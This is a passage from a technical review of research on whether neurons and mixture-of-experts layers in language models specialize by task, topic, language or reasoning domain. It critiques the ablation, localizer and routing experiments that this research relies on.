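where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the expert's average probability. With four experts and one expert per token, an even split gives a penalty of 1, while sending every token to the same expert with full confidence gives 4. The penalty depends on how many tokens each expert receives and not on which ones, so it leaves open what the experts specialize in.

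### Dividing an ordinary layer into experts

Most of the research on task neurons concerns ordinary models, which have no built-in experts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, showed how to divide their layers after training. They split each feed-forward layer of T5 into groups of 32 neurons, using one of two methods:

- Clustering puts neurons with similar input weights together, on the assumption that they respond to the same inputs. The algorithm is a version of k-means that produces clusters of equal size.
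- The co-activation method links every pair of neurons. The strength of a link is the product of the two activations, added up over many inputs. An algorithm then cuts the network of links into equal parts so that the strong links fall inside the parts.

Take a layer with four neurons and these activations on three inputs:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
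| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The link between neurons 1 and 3 has strength 2 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 8, the link between neurons 2 and 4 has strength 4, and all other links have strength 0. The method therefore groups neurons 1 and 3 into one expert and neurons 2 and 4 into another.

This regrouping doesn't change what the layer computes, because its output is a sum over neurons and the order of a sum doesn't matter. In matrix form, let $a$ be the row of activations, $W$ the output weights and $\Pi$ the permutation matrix that reorders the neurons. Then

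$$(a\,\Pi)(\Pi^{\top} W) = a\,W$$

because $\Pi\,\Pi^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. The output can change only if the model skips some experts. On input A it can skip the second expert at no cost, since neurons 2 and 4 are both at zero. To choose which experts to skip, Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained a small router for each layer to predict the sum of the positive activations in each expert.

The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers contain functional groups of neurons, but their control experiment weakens that conclusion. The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large with 20% of the experts in use. An ideal router selects experts by their actual activations, so no real system could use it to save time.

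| Grouping | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | None | 96.2% | 89.5% | 81.3% |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9% | 87.3% | 80.0% |
| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Random | Trained | 94.1% | 84.1% | 75.0% |
| Co-activation | Trained | 95.4% | 87.5% | 79.0% |

With an ideal router, even random groups lose at most 2.2 points, mostly because activations are sparse. If 5% of neurons are active, a random group of 32 contains only one or two of them on average, and the groups with the strongest activations supply most of the layer's output. Grouping by co-activation helps more with a trained router, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, presumably because the activity of a coherent group is easier to predict. The experiment is good evidence that some neurons tend to be active together, but it doesn't show that they share a function.

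The groups also differ in how often they are active. In T5-Small, the router selected some experts for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. The inputs that reached a rarely used expert resembled one another, so these experts may have narrower functions.

### Testing whether functions gather in experts

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested whether neurons with the same function end up in the same expert. They compared Switch Transformer, which has experts from the start of training, with a T5 model that they had divided into experts by MoEfication. Both had 16 experts per layer. In T5, the division only labeled each neuron and did not change how the model ran.

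They defined 576 "sub-functions", each a question with two possible answers:

- 529 concern word senses. The neuron has to separate sentences that use a word in one sense from sentences that use it in another.
- 39 concern facts. For one type of relation, the neuron has to separate true statements from statements in which a random name or thing has replaced the right one.
- 8 concern tasks. They come from seven datasets, including SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, which supplies two of the eight.

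They used no soft prompts. They defined a neuron's activation on a text as its maximum over the text's tokens, and measured its predictivity by average precision. To compute this, they ranked the texts from highest to lowest activation. At each positive text, they calculated the share of texts up to that point that were positive, then averaged these shares. If the order is positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. They repeated the calculation with the order reversed and kept the higher value.

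For each sub-function, they selected the 1% of neurons in each layer with the highest predictivity. Some neurons in an untrained network would also meet this relative standard. The selected task neurons may be much weaker predictors than skill neurons, since taking the maximum over a sentence had worked poorly for Wang, Wen and colleagues. But the best neurons in the pretrained models predicted all three kinds of sub-function clearly better than the best in untrained models. The best neurons for tasks were in the upper layers.

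The next step was a statistical test for each expert. If the selected neurons fell into experts at random, the number in any one expert would follow a hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, such as the number of aces in a hand of cards. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues added up an expert's selected neurons over all the sub-functions of one kind. They called the expert functional if chance would produce so high a total less than once in a thousand times. They also computed a modularization degree, which compares the total with an even spread:

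$$\text{degree} = \frac{r / n_E}{M k / N}$$

Here $r$ is the expert's total, $n_E$ the number of neurons in the expert, $M$ the number of sub-functions, $k$ the number of neurons selected for each, and $N$ the number of neurons in the layer.

Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons in 16 experts of 192 each, and the method selects 31 neurons for each of the eight tasks. That makes 248 selections, an average of 15.5 per expert. An expert needs at least 29 selections to pass the test. If one expert has 50, its degree is (50/192) divided by (248/3,072), or 3.2.

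The table gives the share of experts that were functional, with the average degree in parentheses. The degree counts as 0 where no expert passes the test, so some averages are below 1.

| Model | Grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, untrained | Random | 0.2% (0.04) | 0.1% (0.02) | 0.1% (0.02) |
| Switch, pretrained | Random | 22.6% (1.04) | 5.2% (0.65) | 0.3% (0.07) |
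| Switch, pretrained | Built-in experts | 35.4% (1.49) | 26.0% (1.56) | 21.9% (1.60) |
| T5, untrained | Random | 1.6% (0.26) | 0.1% (0.03) | 0.1% (0.02) |
| T5, pretrained | Random | 25.2% (1.20) | 6.1% (1.03) | 0.7% (0.22) |
| T5, pretrained | MoEfication | 33.8% (2.00) | 21.4% (2.69) | 12.0% (3.28) |

Random groups in the pretrained models pass the word-sense test surprisingly often. The test assumes that the 529 sub-functions are independent, but a neuron that is good at one is often good at many others, so a group with a few such neurons gets a high total. The random groups are therefore a better baseline than the p-value. Against this baseline, the result is modest for word senses and very clear for tasks.

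In T5, the functional experts are 12% of all experts and hold 3.28 times their even share of the selected task neurons, or roughly 39% of them. The same estimate for Switch Transformer is about 35%. Most of the selected neurons in both models are therefore outside the functional experts.

Another, simpler explanation for the T5 result is that MoEfication groups neurons that have similar weights or are active together. Such neurons have similar activations on any dataset, and therefore similar predictivity for any labels, even meaningless ones. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the concentration comes from the grouping method. The comparison with random groups can't show this because random grouping separates similar neurons. Switch Transformer is better evidence because nobody grouped its neurons by similarity, and 21.9% of its experts are functional for tasks,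 compared with 0.3% of random groups.

### What happens when experts are disturbed

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues then divided each layer of T5 into 96 smaller experts and ranked these by their predictivity on four datasets. They added strong random noise, with a standard deviation of 2, to the top-ranked experts in the last four layers. Adding noise to the top 10% of experts in those layers, or about 3% of all the experts in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to about chance.

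Adding the noise to more than 6% of the neurons in those layers did more damage when the neurons made up whole experts than when the same number were chosen individually for high predictivity. Experts also include neurons with lower predictivity, so individual predictivity can't explain the difference. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues infer that the neurons in an expert cooperate.

The result supports the claim that these groups matter more to the model than their members' individual scores suggest, but it doesn't show that a group has a particular function. The experiment didn't add noise to randomly chosen experts, so disturbing any group of similar neurons might be as harmful. This could happen if neurons in the same expert have similar output vectors, because their noise would add up in one direction of the residual stream instead of spreading over many. Accuracy also fell on five datasets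 that were not used in the ranking, so the experts may serve reading or classification in general. The experiment didn't test any unrelated ability, which should have survived if the experts had a specific function.

Adding noise to neurons also differs from removing them. Most of T5's neurons output zero on a given token, and the noise activates many of them, so some of the damage may come from false signals rather than the loss of correct ones.

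The Switch Transformer experiment comes closer to removal. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues restricted the routers in the last four layers to either functional experts or an equal number of randomly chosen non-functional ones. They then fine-tuned the output weights and routers of those layers on 128 examples per task. The table gives the average accuracy over eight runs.

| Task | All experts | Only non-functional | Only functional |
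|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 72.11% | 72.96% | 73.14% |
| MNLI | 53.94% | 50.94% | 56.24% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 75.83% | 75.18% | 77.24% |
| RTE (implication) | 65.66% | 65.30% | 65.43% |
| QNLI | 75.16% | 76.19% | 78.34% |
| QQP | 77.14% | 76.80% | 78.26% |
| SST-2 | 92.79% | 92.10% | 92.53% |
| Average | 73.23% | 72.78% | 74.45% |

Avoiding the functional experts lowered accuracy by only 0.45 points on average, and accuracy rose on two tasks. The standard deviations between runs were as high as 4 points, so a loss this small could easily be due to chance. After a little fine-tuning, the model does about as well without its functional experts, which makes them much like group R in the first section's made-up example.

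The last two columns give more support to specialization. Functional experts did better than non-functional ones on all seven tasks, by an average of 1.67 points. If the labels were unrelated to performance, this would happen by chance once in 128 times. Functional experts seem to be a slightly better starting point for learning these tasks, but they aren't necessary. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because the T5 models had no chance to adapt to the noise.

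### When the groups form

To see when functional experts appear, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues pretrained T5 and Switch Transformer from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy of the model every 5,000 steps. The share of functional experts and their degree rose quickly and then stayed fairly level. In Switch Transformer, the share fluctuated strongly around step 20,000 and took longer to settle than in T5.

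Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also measured how fast the ranking of experts changed during training. For each sub-function, they ranked the experts in a layer by the average predictivity of their neurons and computed Spearman's correlation between the rankings at consecutive checkpoints. This correlation reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, whereas the rankings of individual neurons didn't settle until about 75%. They interpret this as a coarse-to-fine process in which the functions of the experts stabilize before the roles of the neurons inside them.

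Averages over many neurons are usually more stable than single values, so one might expect experts to settle sooner whatever they do. As a control, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tracked random groups of the same size, which settled more slowly than the experts. But this control doesn't remove the effect of averaging. Suppose a tenth of the variation in predictivity depends on a neuron's expert and never changes. The other nine tenths is individual, and its correlation between checkpoints is 0.5. The overall correlation for neurons is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Averaging over 192 neurons divides the individual part by 192, so the correlation for experts is

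$$\frac{0.1 + 0.45/192}{0.1 + 0.9/192} \approx 0.98$$

For random groups it stays at 0.55, because averaging shrinks both parts equally. The ranking of experts can therefore look settled while most differences between neurons are still changing. The results fit a coarse-to-fine process, but the coarse part may account for only a small share of what neurons do.

A correlation of 0.9 between neighboring checkpoints also allows the ranking to change a lot over time. At 15% of training, 34 intervals remain. If independent changes kept the correlation at 0.9 across each interval, the ranking at 15% would have a correlation of only about 0.03 with the final one. The actual correlations kept rising, so the drift must have been smaller, but comparing each checkpoint with the final one would measure it directly.

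In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) compared routing during training with routing at the end. They recorded which 8 of the 64 experts processed each token and counted how many were the same at the end of training. After 1% of training, up to about 60% matched, depending on the layer, compared with 12.5% by chance. After 40% of training, up to about 80% matched. The first layer settled much more slowly than the rest. This is stronger evidence that the division of work forms early, although it concerns which tokens an expert receives and not what the expert does with them.

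Zhang, Zeng and colleagues grouped T5's neurons by applying MoEfication to the last checkpoint, and used the same groups for all earlier ones. This probably doesn't make the groups look older than they are. If the neurons in each group had nothing in common early on, the groups would have behaved like random ones at that stage, and they didn't. But the method can't detect groups that formed early and later broke up. The analysis therefore shows that the final groups already had distinct functions early in training, but not that the grouping itself had stabilized. Applying MoEfication to each checkpoint and comparing the resulting groups would test that. Switch Transformer avoids the problem because each expert contains the same neurons throughout training, and its experts also stabilized before its neurons did.

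### Skills and whole weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied units much larger than neurons and found little sign that skills have separate locations. They treated each weight matrix in three models of the Llama 2 type as a module, and linked skills to modules in two steps. First, they asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets requires. Then they pruned each model separately for each dataset and counted a module as important if many of its weights survived and accuracy changed little.

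Bhandari and colleagues grouped skills that rely on the same modules and compared these groups with standard categories from cognitive science, such as memory and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08. The groups of modules still differed in their mix of skills.

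They also fine-tuned the models on datasets that require particular skills. Training the modules linked to those skills changed the weights most, but it did not clearly improve accuracy over training random modules, and training all modules worked best. They conclude that skills are distributed across the network. The accuracy result resembles Leng and Xiong's overlap experiment, in which the choice of neurons to train mattered little.

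The study analyzes whole weight matrices, which limits what it can show about groups of neurons. One feed-forward matrix contains the input or output weights of every neuron in its layer. A layer could have one expert for arithmetic and another for sentiment, and all of its matrices would still count as important for both. The labels are also rough, since multiple-choice questions on many subjects call for "reasoning". The study is therefore weak evidence against smaller functional groups, though it is reasonable evidence against locating skills in whole matrices.

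### Whether built-in experts specialize by topic, token or task

Early studies of released mixture-of-experts models disagreed about what the experts do. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that experts specialized little by topic or programming language, but more by natural language and in mathematics. The clearest pattern was that the router sent certain tokens to the same few experts regardless of context. Muennighoff and colleagues found much stronger preferences for particular kinds of text in OLMoE, where one expert in the first layer processed nearly all tokens from scientific papers. In Mixtral, an older model with 8 experts per layer, every expert processed close to the 25% of tokens expected by chance from each kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect this is because Mixtral's experts started as copies of the same ordinary layer.

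An expert may be used more for one topic because it specializes in words common in that topic. In OLMoE's layer 7, one expert specialized in religious words, another in family members and a third in place names. The router often selected the same experts for scientific papers and computer code, and one of these experts mostly processed units and measurements, which are common in both.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that both views use the wrong level of detail. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of every expert in selected layers of OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3-30B, based on the 20 texts where the expert added most to the residual stream. A second model used each description to distinguish new texts that strongly activated the expert from texts that activated other experts, scoring above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts. The descriptions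 are often narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 continues lists of Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues call such units task experts, though these tasks are much narrower than classifying sentiment or summarizing an article.

Herbst and colleagues tested 30 of the OLMoE descriptions on new sentences in which the expert should promote a particular word. For an expert that completes set phrases, the sentence might contain "the elephant in the" and the word would be "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the right word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, which is less than the 87.5% expected by chance, since OLMoE uses 8 of 64 experts. The evidence for the descriptions therefore comes from the first result, which shows that they predict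 an expert's direct contribution. The researchers disabled no experts, so the test doesn't show whether the model depends on that contribution.

Their numerical argument for narrow specialization is weaker. They divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words that each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In the upper layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign of narrow roles. But splitting clusters into smaller ones can never reduce this measure, so even an expert that covers a broad topic would normally score higher with more clusters.

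Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons inside experts identify concepts better than single neurons in ordinary layers. If this holds, experts would contain fewer polysemantic neurons. But for each expert, they used only the tokens the router had sent to it. If 95% of those tokens are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" would score 0.97 on their measure. Unless they rebalanced the tokens, the router's selection of tokens may explain part of the advantage.

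Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They sorted questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, into nine subject areas and recorded the router's probabilities in three models. In the layers they highlight, two to five experts received 30% to 70% of the total probability across all subjects. The average Jaccard index between the top experts for two subjects was about 0.87, whereas random selection would give 0.07 or less. They call these shared experts a "standing committee" and suggest that they handle grammar and the framing of questions, while other experts supply specialized knowledge.

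However, they recorded routing at the last token of each question unless they specified otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way, for instance with "Answer:", and the model must always produce a letter next. An expert that handles particular tokens or answer formats would therefore look like a member of the committee even if routing over the rest of the question depended heavily on the subject. This makes the high overlap weak evidence against specialization by topic.

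Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to more than 35%. When the model did answer, it was right less than 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. This looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of knowledge. They acknowledge that they didn't compare blocking the committee with blocking random experts or other experts that the router selects equally often.

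Wang, Bhagia and Min ran the clearest test of specialization by topic. They trained a model with 128 experts per layer, 8 of them active on each token. For each subject area in MMLU, they kept only the quarter of experts that the router used most. Accuracy fell by about 10 points, and by about 15 points when they kept an eighth. A more elaborate method for choosing the experts didn't prevent the sharp decline. This suggests that the model's knowledge of a subject such as physics or law wasn't concentrated in a few experts, since keeping those experts should have preserved most of its performance. When Wang, Bhagia and Min clustered tokens by their routing, the clusters corresponded to prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

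A second model, EMO, has the same architecture and training data but one additional constraint. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all tokens and picks a pool of experts, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random between documents so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. The training uses no topic labels.

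EMO lost only about 1 point with a quarter of its experts and about 3 with an eighth. Its token clusters corresponded to topics such as health, American politics and film reviews. With all experts available, EMO scored 0.4 points higher than the ordinary model on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests. Mixture-of-experts models can therefore specialize by topic with little loss in performance, but in this comparison they did so only when training made the tokens of a document share experts.

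## Separate neurons for language and for different kinds of reasoning

The experts in EMO specialize by topic, such as health or politics. The human brain instead has one network of regions for language and others for formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people's minds. People with damage to the language regions can often still do arithmetic. Several research groups have tested whether ordinary transformers, which have no built-in parts for these abilities, develop a similar division during training.

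### A localizer for language

Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a test called a localizer. They record brain activity while the person reads sentences and lists of made-up words, then select the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences. Activity from processes that both tasks need, such as recognizing letters, should cancel out.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this contrast on language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words from brain studies. For each unit, they compared the average activation on sentences, $\bar a_S$, with the average on non-words, $\bar a_N$, using Welch's t-statistic:

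$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations of the activations in the two conditions. The units with the highest $t$ make up the model's "language network". These units are entries of the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, so it has 131,072 such units. Setting one to zero deletes everything the layers so far have added to that entry, which is more drastic than zeroing one feed-forward neuron.

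The study by AlKhamissi and colleagues covers 18 models, with ten in each experiment. One of the language tests was BLiMP, in which the model has to prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair. Zeroing the 0.125% most selective units lowered average accuracy across the ten models from 82.7% to 71.7%, and zeroing the most selective 1% lowered it to 58.7%. Since guessing would score 50%, the larger drop removed about three quarters of the models' advantage over guessing. Zeroing a random 1% left accuracy at 80.8%.

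The units are necessary for language, but that doesn't show they are specific to it. After losing 1% of its units, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the ablated models can't understand their input, so they fail at every task given in words, which includes arithmetic word problems. Their result therefore doesn't show the pattern seen in brain damage, where other abilities survive the loss of language.

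Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the localizer found something other than a language network. Some entries of the residual stream have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and models break down when these entries are even slightly wrong. A method that looks for large differences in activation could pick these entries, while random sets of units would mostly exclude them. The t-statistic reduces this risk because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves $t$ unchanged, but it would still select an outlier whose activation differs reliably between sentences and non-words. In Gemma 2B, zeroing a random 1% of units lowered BLiMP accuracy from 81.1% to 72.2%, much more than in the other models, which supports the suspicion that a few entries matter for everything.

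The comparison with brain recordings is also limited. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the selected units to predict activity in people's language regions, and small sets of these units predicted it better than random sets of the same size. But they found no significant difference with sets of 0.5% or 1% of the model's units, the sizes at which ablation did the most damage.

### Weak results for reasoning and social tasks

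AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two more localizers. For reasoning, they contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones, because a set of brain regions called the multiple demand network responds more to difficult tasks. For social reasoning, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. They zeroed the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics (MATH) and on questions about where a character thinks an object is (ToMi). The table gives their results averaged across models.

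| Test | Intact | Selected 1% zeroed | Random 1% zeroed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% | 50% |
| MATH | 37.5% | 34.3% | 35.7% | 25% |
| ToMi | 64.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 50% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialized units for reasoning in three of the ten models and for social tasks in four. On average, though, zeroing the social units did no more damage than zeroing random ones. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy on ToMi was 53.5% after zeroing random units and 66.8% after zeroing the selected ones. Because such differences occur in both directions, favorable results in a few models are weak evidence of specialization. The social localizer is also noisy because it ranks more than 100,000 units using only 20 stories, so much of the top 1% could have been selected by chance.

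A larger follow-up that shares two authors with the original study had more negative results. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing random units or the least active ones. On MATH, zeroing the least active units did the most damage. Zeroing units from the arithmetic localizer also impaired social reasoning more than zeroing units from the social localizer did.

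These failures don't show that models lack specialized neurons for reasoning. Jamaa and colleagues point out that they looked only at the output of each layer, so they could have missed specialization among the neurons within a layer. In addition, the localizer selects units because they are active in one condition, but earlier sections give several examples of active neurons that have little effect on the answer.

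### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle searched for circuits instead. A circuit is a small part of a model that can perform a task while the rest of the model receives misleading information. To test a circuit for verb agreement, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but gave every connection outside the circuit the values it has for "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit contains what the task needs. They measured this by the circuit's faithfulness,

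$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's score, $m_C$ the score with only the circuit working normally, and $m_\emptyset$ the score when the whole model runs on the contrasting input. If these are 0.8, 0.56 and −0.8, the faithfulness is 1.36/1.6, or 85%.

They examined five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five tasks were "formal", testing the form of language, such as verb agreement or the plural of an invented word. The other five were "functional", such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital. For each task, they found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, the circuits contained between 0.71% and 3.00% of a model's connections. The table compares the circuits of different tasks in two ways.

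| Pair of tasks | Median overlap (Jaccard index) | Median faithfulness of one task's circuit on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Two formal tasks share barely more connections than a formal and a functional task do, so the overlaps give little evidence of a language network. Clustering the tasks by faithfulness scores did put all five formal tasks together, apart from the functional ones, but the scores are low everywhere. A circuit for one formal task typically recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another, so the formal tasks are far from sharing a single grammar system.

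This analysis probably misses some of the separation because its connections link whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same layer appear to share it. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with single entries of each component's output, which they call neurons, although these are not feed-forward neurons. The overlaps were low for nearly all pairs of tasks, and the faithfulness scores separated formal from functional tasks more clearly.

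Closely related grammatical tasks do share units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applies a localizer to 67 grammatical phenomena in English. Subject-verb, pronoun-antecedent, and determiner-noun agreement activated overlapping sets of units. The same was true in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more units for subject-verb agreement. This is compatible with the circuit results, because agreement is much narrower than grammar, and Hanna and colleagues included only two agreement tasks.

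### Neurons for parts of speech

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for feed-forward neurons in Llama 3 8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They took unfinished sentences from a large collection of British English and kept those whose next word almost had to belong to one category. They scored each neuron on each sentence with integrated gradients. For each layer and category, they kept the 100 neurons that most often scored in the top 5% of their layer. They then used a statistical test to remove neurons that appeared equally often for all four categories, which left 5,228 neurons, or 1.1% of the total.

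Disabling all of these neurons changed the predicted word's category in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons.

| Category of the original prediction | Key neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

These neurons clearly matter for predicting the next word, but the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to grammar. The ranking favors neurons with a strong effect on the output, which randomly chosen neurons mostly lack, and a model with widespread damage would also produce words of the wrong category. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled the neurons for all four categories together. The evidence of specialization would have been better if they had disabled only the verb neurons and found that the model got worse at predicting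 verbs than at predicting nouns.

They also trained a classifier to identify the category of the next word from these neurons, and its average accuracy was 84%. They take this to mean that the neurons' activity reveals the category. However, the classifier's inputs recorded which neurons had high integrated-gradient scores, not the neurons' activations. Computing those scores requires choosing an output to explain, so the scores give the classifier some information about the answer, which makes the 84% hard to interpret.

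### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues returned to the comparison between language and reasoning in August 2026, this time with feed-forward neurons and with reasoning split into three domains. Their 46 tasks each consist of pairs of nearly identical inputs with different answers:

- Language has 8 tasks, most of them on agreement. Changing "this" to "these" changes the noun that should follow from "hat" to "hats", for example.
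- Formal reasoning has 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".
- Physical reasoning has 9 tasks, for instance whether an object floats or sinks.
- Social reasoning has 9 tasks, such as how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition.

They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. In each model, they used attribution patching to rank the feed-forward neurons for each task and kept the top 0.1% of those that supported the right answer, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons. The neuron sets for two tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard index of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by this overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

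A Jaccard index of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain have only about 23% of their top neurons in common. For tasks in different domains, the share is about 6%. That is still far more than chance would produce, since random sets of this size would have a Jaccard index of only 0.05%.

The ablation results in the first section, a drop of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains, are averages over all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. The pattern was similar in all six models.

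| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

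The average of 25.9 points mainly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average to 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating neurons from other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half as much as ablating the social neurons did, and neither ablation comparison for this domain was statistically significant. The neurons for social tasks overlapped significantly more with each other than with those for other domains, so the social tasks do share neurons, but there is little evidence that the model depends on those neurons.

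The language tasks may also share neurons because five of the eight test grammatical agreement, three of them between determiner and noun. A set of agreement neurons would produce much of the overlap by itself.

The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons were also common in early layers. Unlike human language regions, which occupy particular places in the brain, the specialized neurons in these models sit next to one another in the same layers. This explains how the circuits of Hanna and colleagues, which treat a feed-forward layer as one component, could overlap about equally for all kinds of tasks.

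### Swapping activations is not removing neurons

The accuracy drops depend heavily on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues used counterfactual ablation in their main experiment, so the selected neurons still carried information, but about the wrong answer. For instance, when the model computed 86 + 15, the neurons behaved as if the problem were 86 + 16.

Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 2 units on the original input and trails it by 2 on the contrasting input, and the selected neurons account for 60% of this 4-unit difference. Replacing their activations with those from the contrasting input lowers the lead by 2.4 units, to −0.4, so the model gives the wrong answer. Setting them to the average of their two activations lowers the lead by only 1.2 units, to 0.8, so the model still answers correctly. A swap can therefore cause errors on problems that the model could solve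 without those neurons.

Han and colleagues tried all three methods in Qwen2.5 32B. The table gives the accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Contrasting activations | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
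| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The other tasks in the domain lose between 1.5 and 8.5 points of accuracy without their top 0.1% of neurons. Even the misleading activations leave most of the ability in place. They lower average accuracy on the 46 tasks across the six models by 25.9 points, from about 84% to about 58%. Guessing would give 25%, because the model has to answer both versions of a problem correctly.

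Swapping activations also skews the comparison between domains. The two versions of an arithmetic problem have the same grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammatical number has nearly the same activation on both. Swapping its activation then changes almost nothing, even if the model needs that neuron to read the problem. The small drops in accuracy across domains are therefore partly a result of the method. Mean and zero ablation don't have this flaw, and applying them to one domain's neurons still lowered accuracy in other domains by only 0.6 to 0.7 points. Although these ablations do much less damage than swapping, they are better evidence that the neurons are specific to a domain.

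Larger groups of neurons are less specific to a domain. With the top 5% of neurons, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. In Qwen2.5 32B, swapping the activations of that many neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within the domain and by 16.6 points in other domains. The most specialized neurons are at the very top of the ranking, so swapping more neurons to lower accuracy further in one domain also lowers it further in the others.

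Han and colleagues also asked the same model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car, zeroing the top 5% of neurons for one domain at a time. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were zeroed, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were zeroed. This resembles the brain-damage pattern that AlKhamissi and colleagues could not produce, but the result comes from a single question, which Han and colleagues present as an illustration.

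### Whether shared vocabulary produces the clusters

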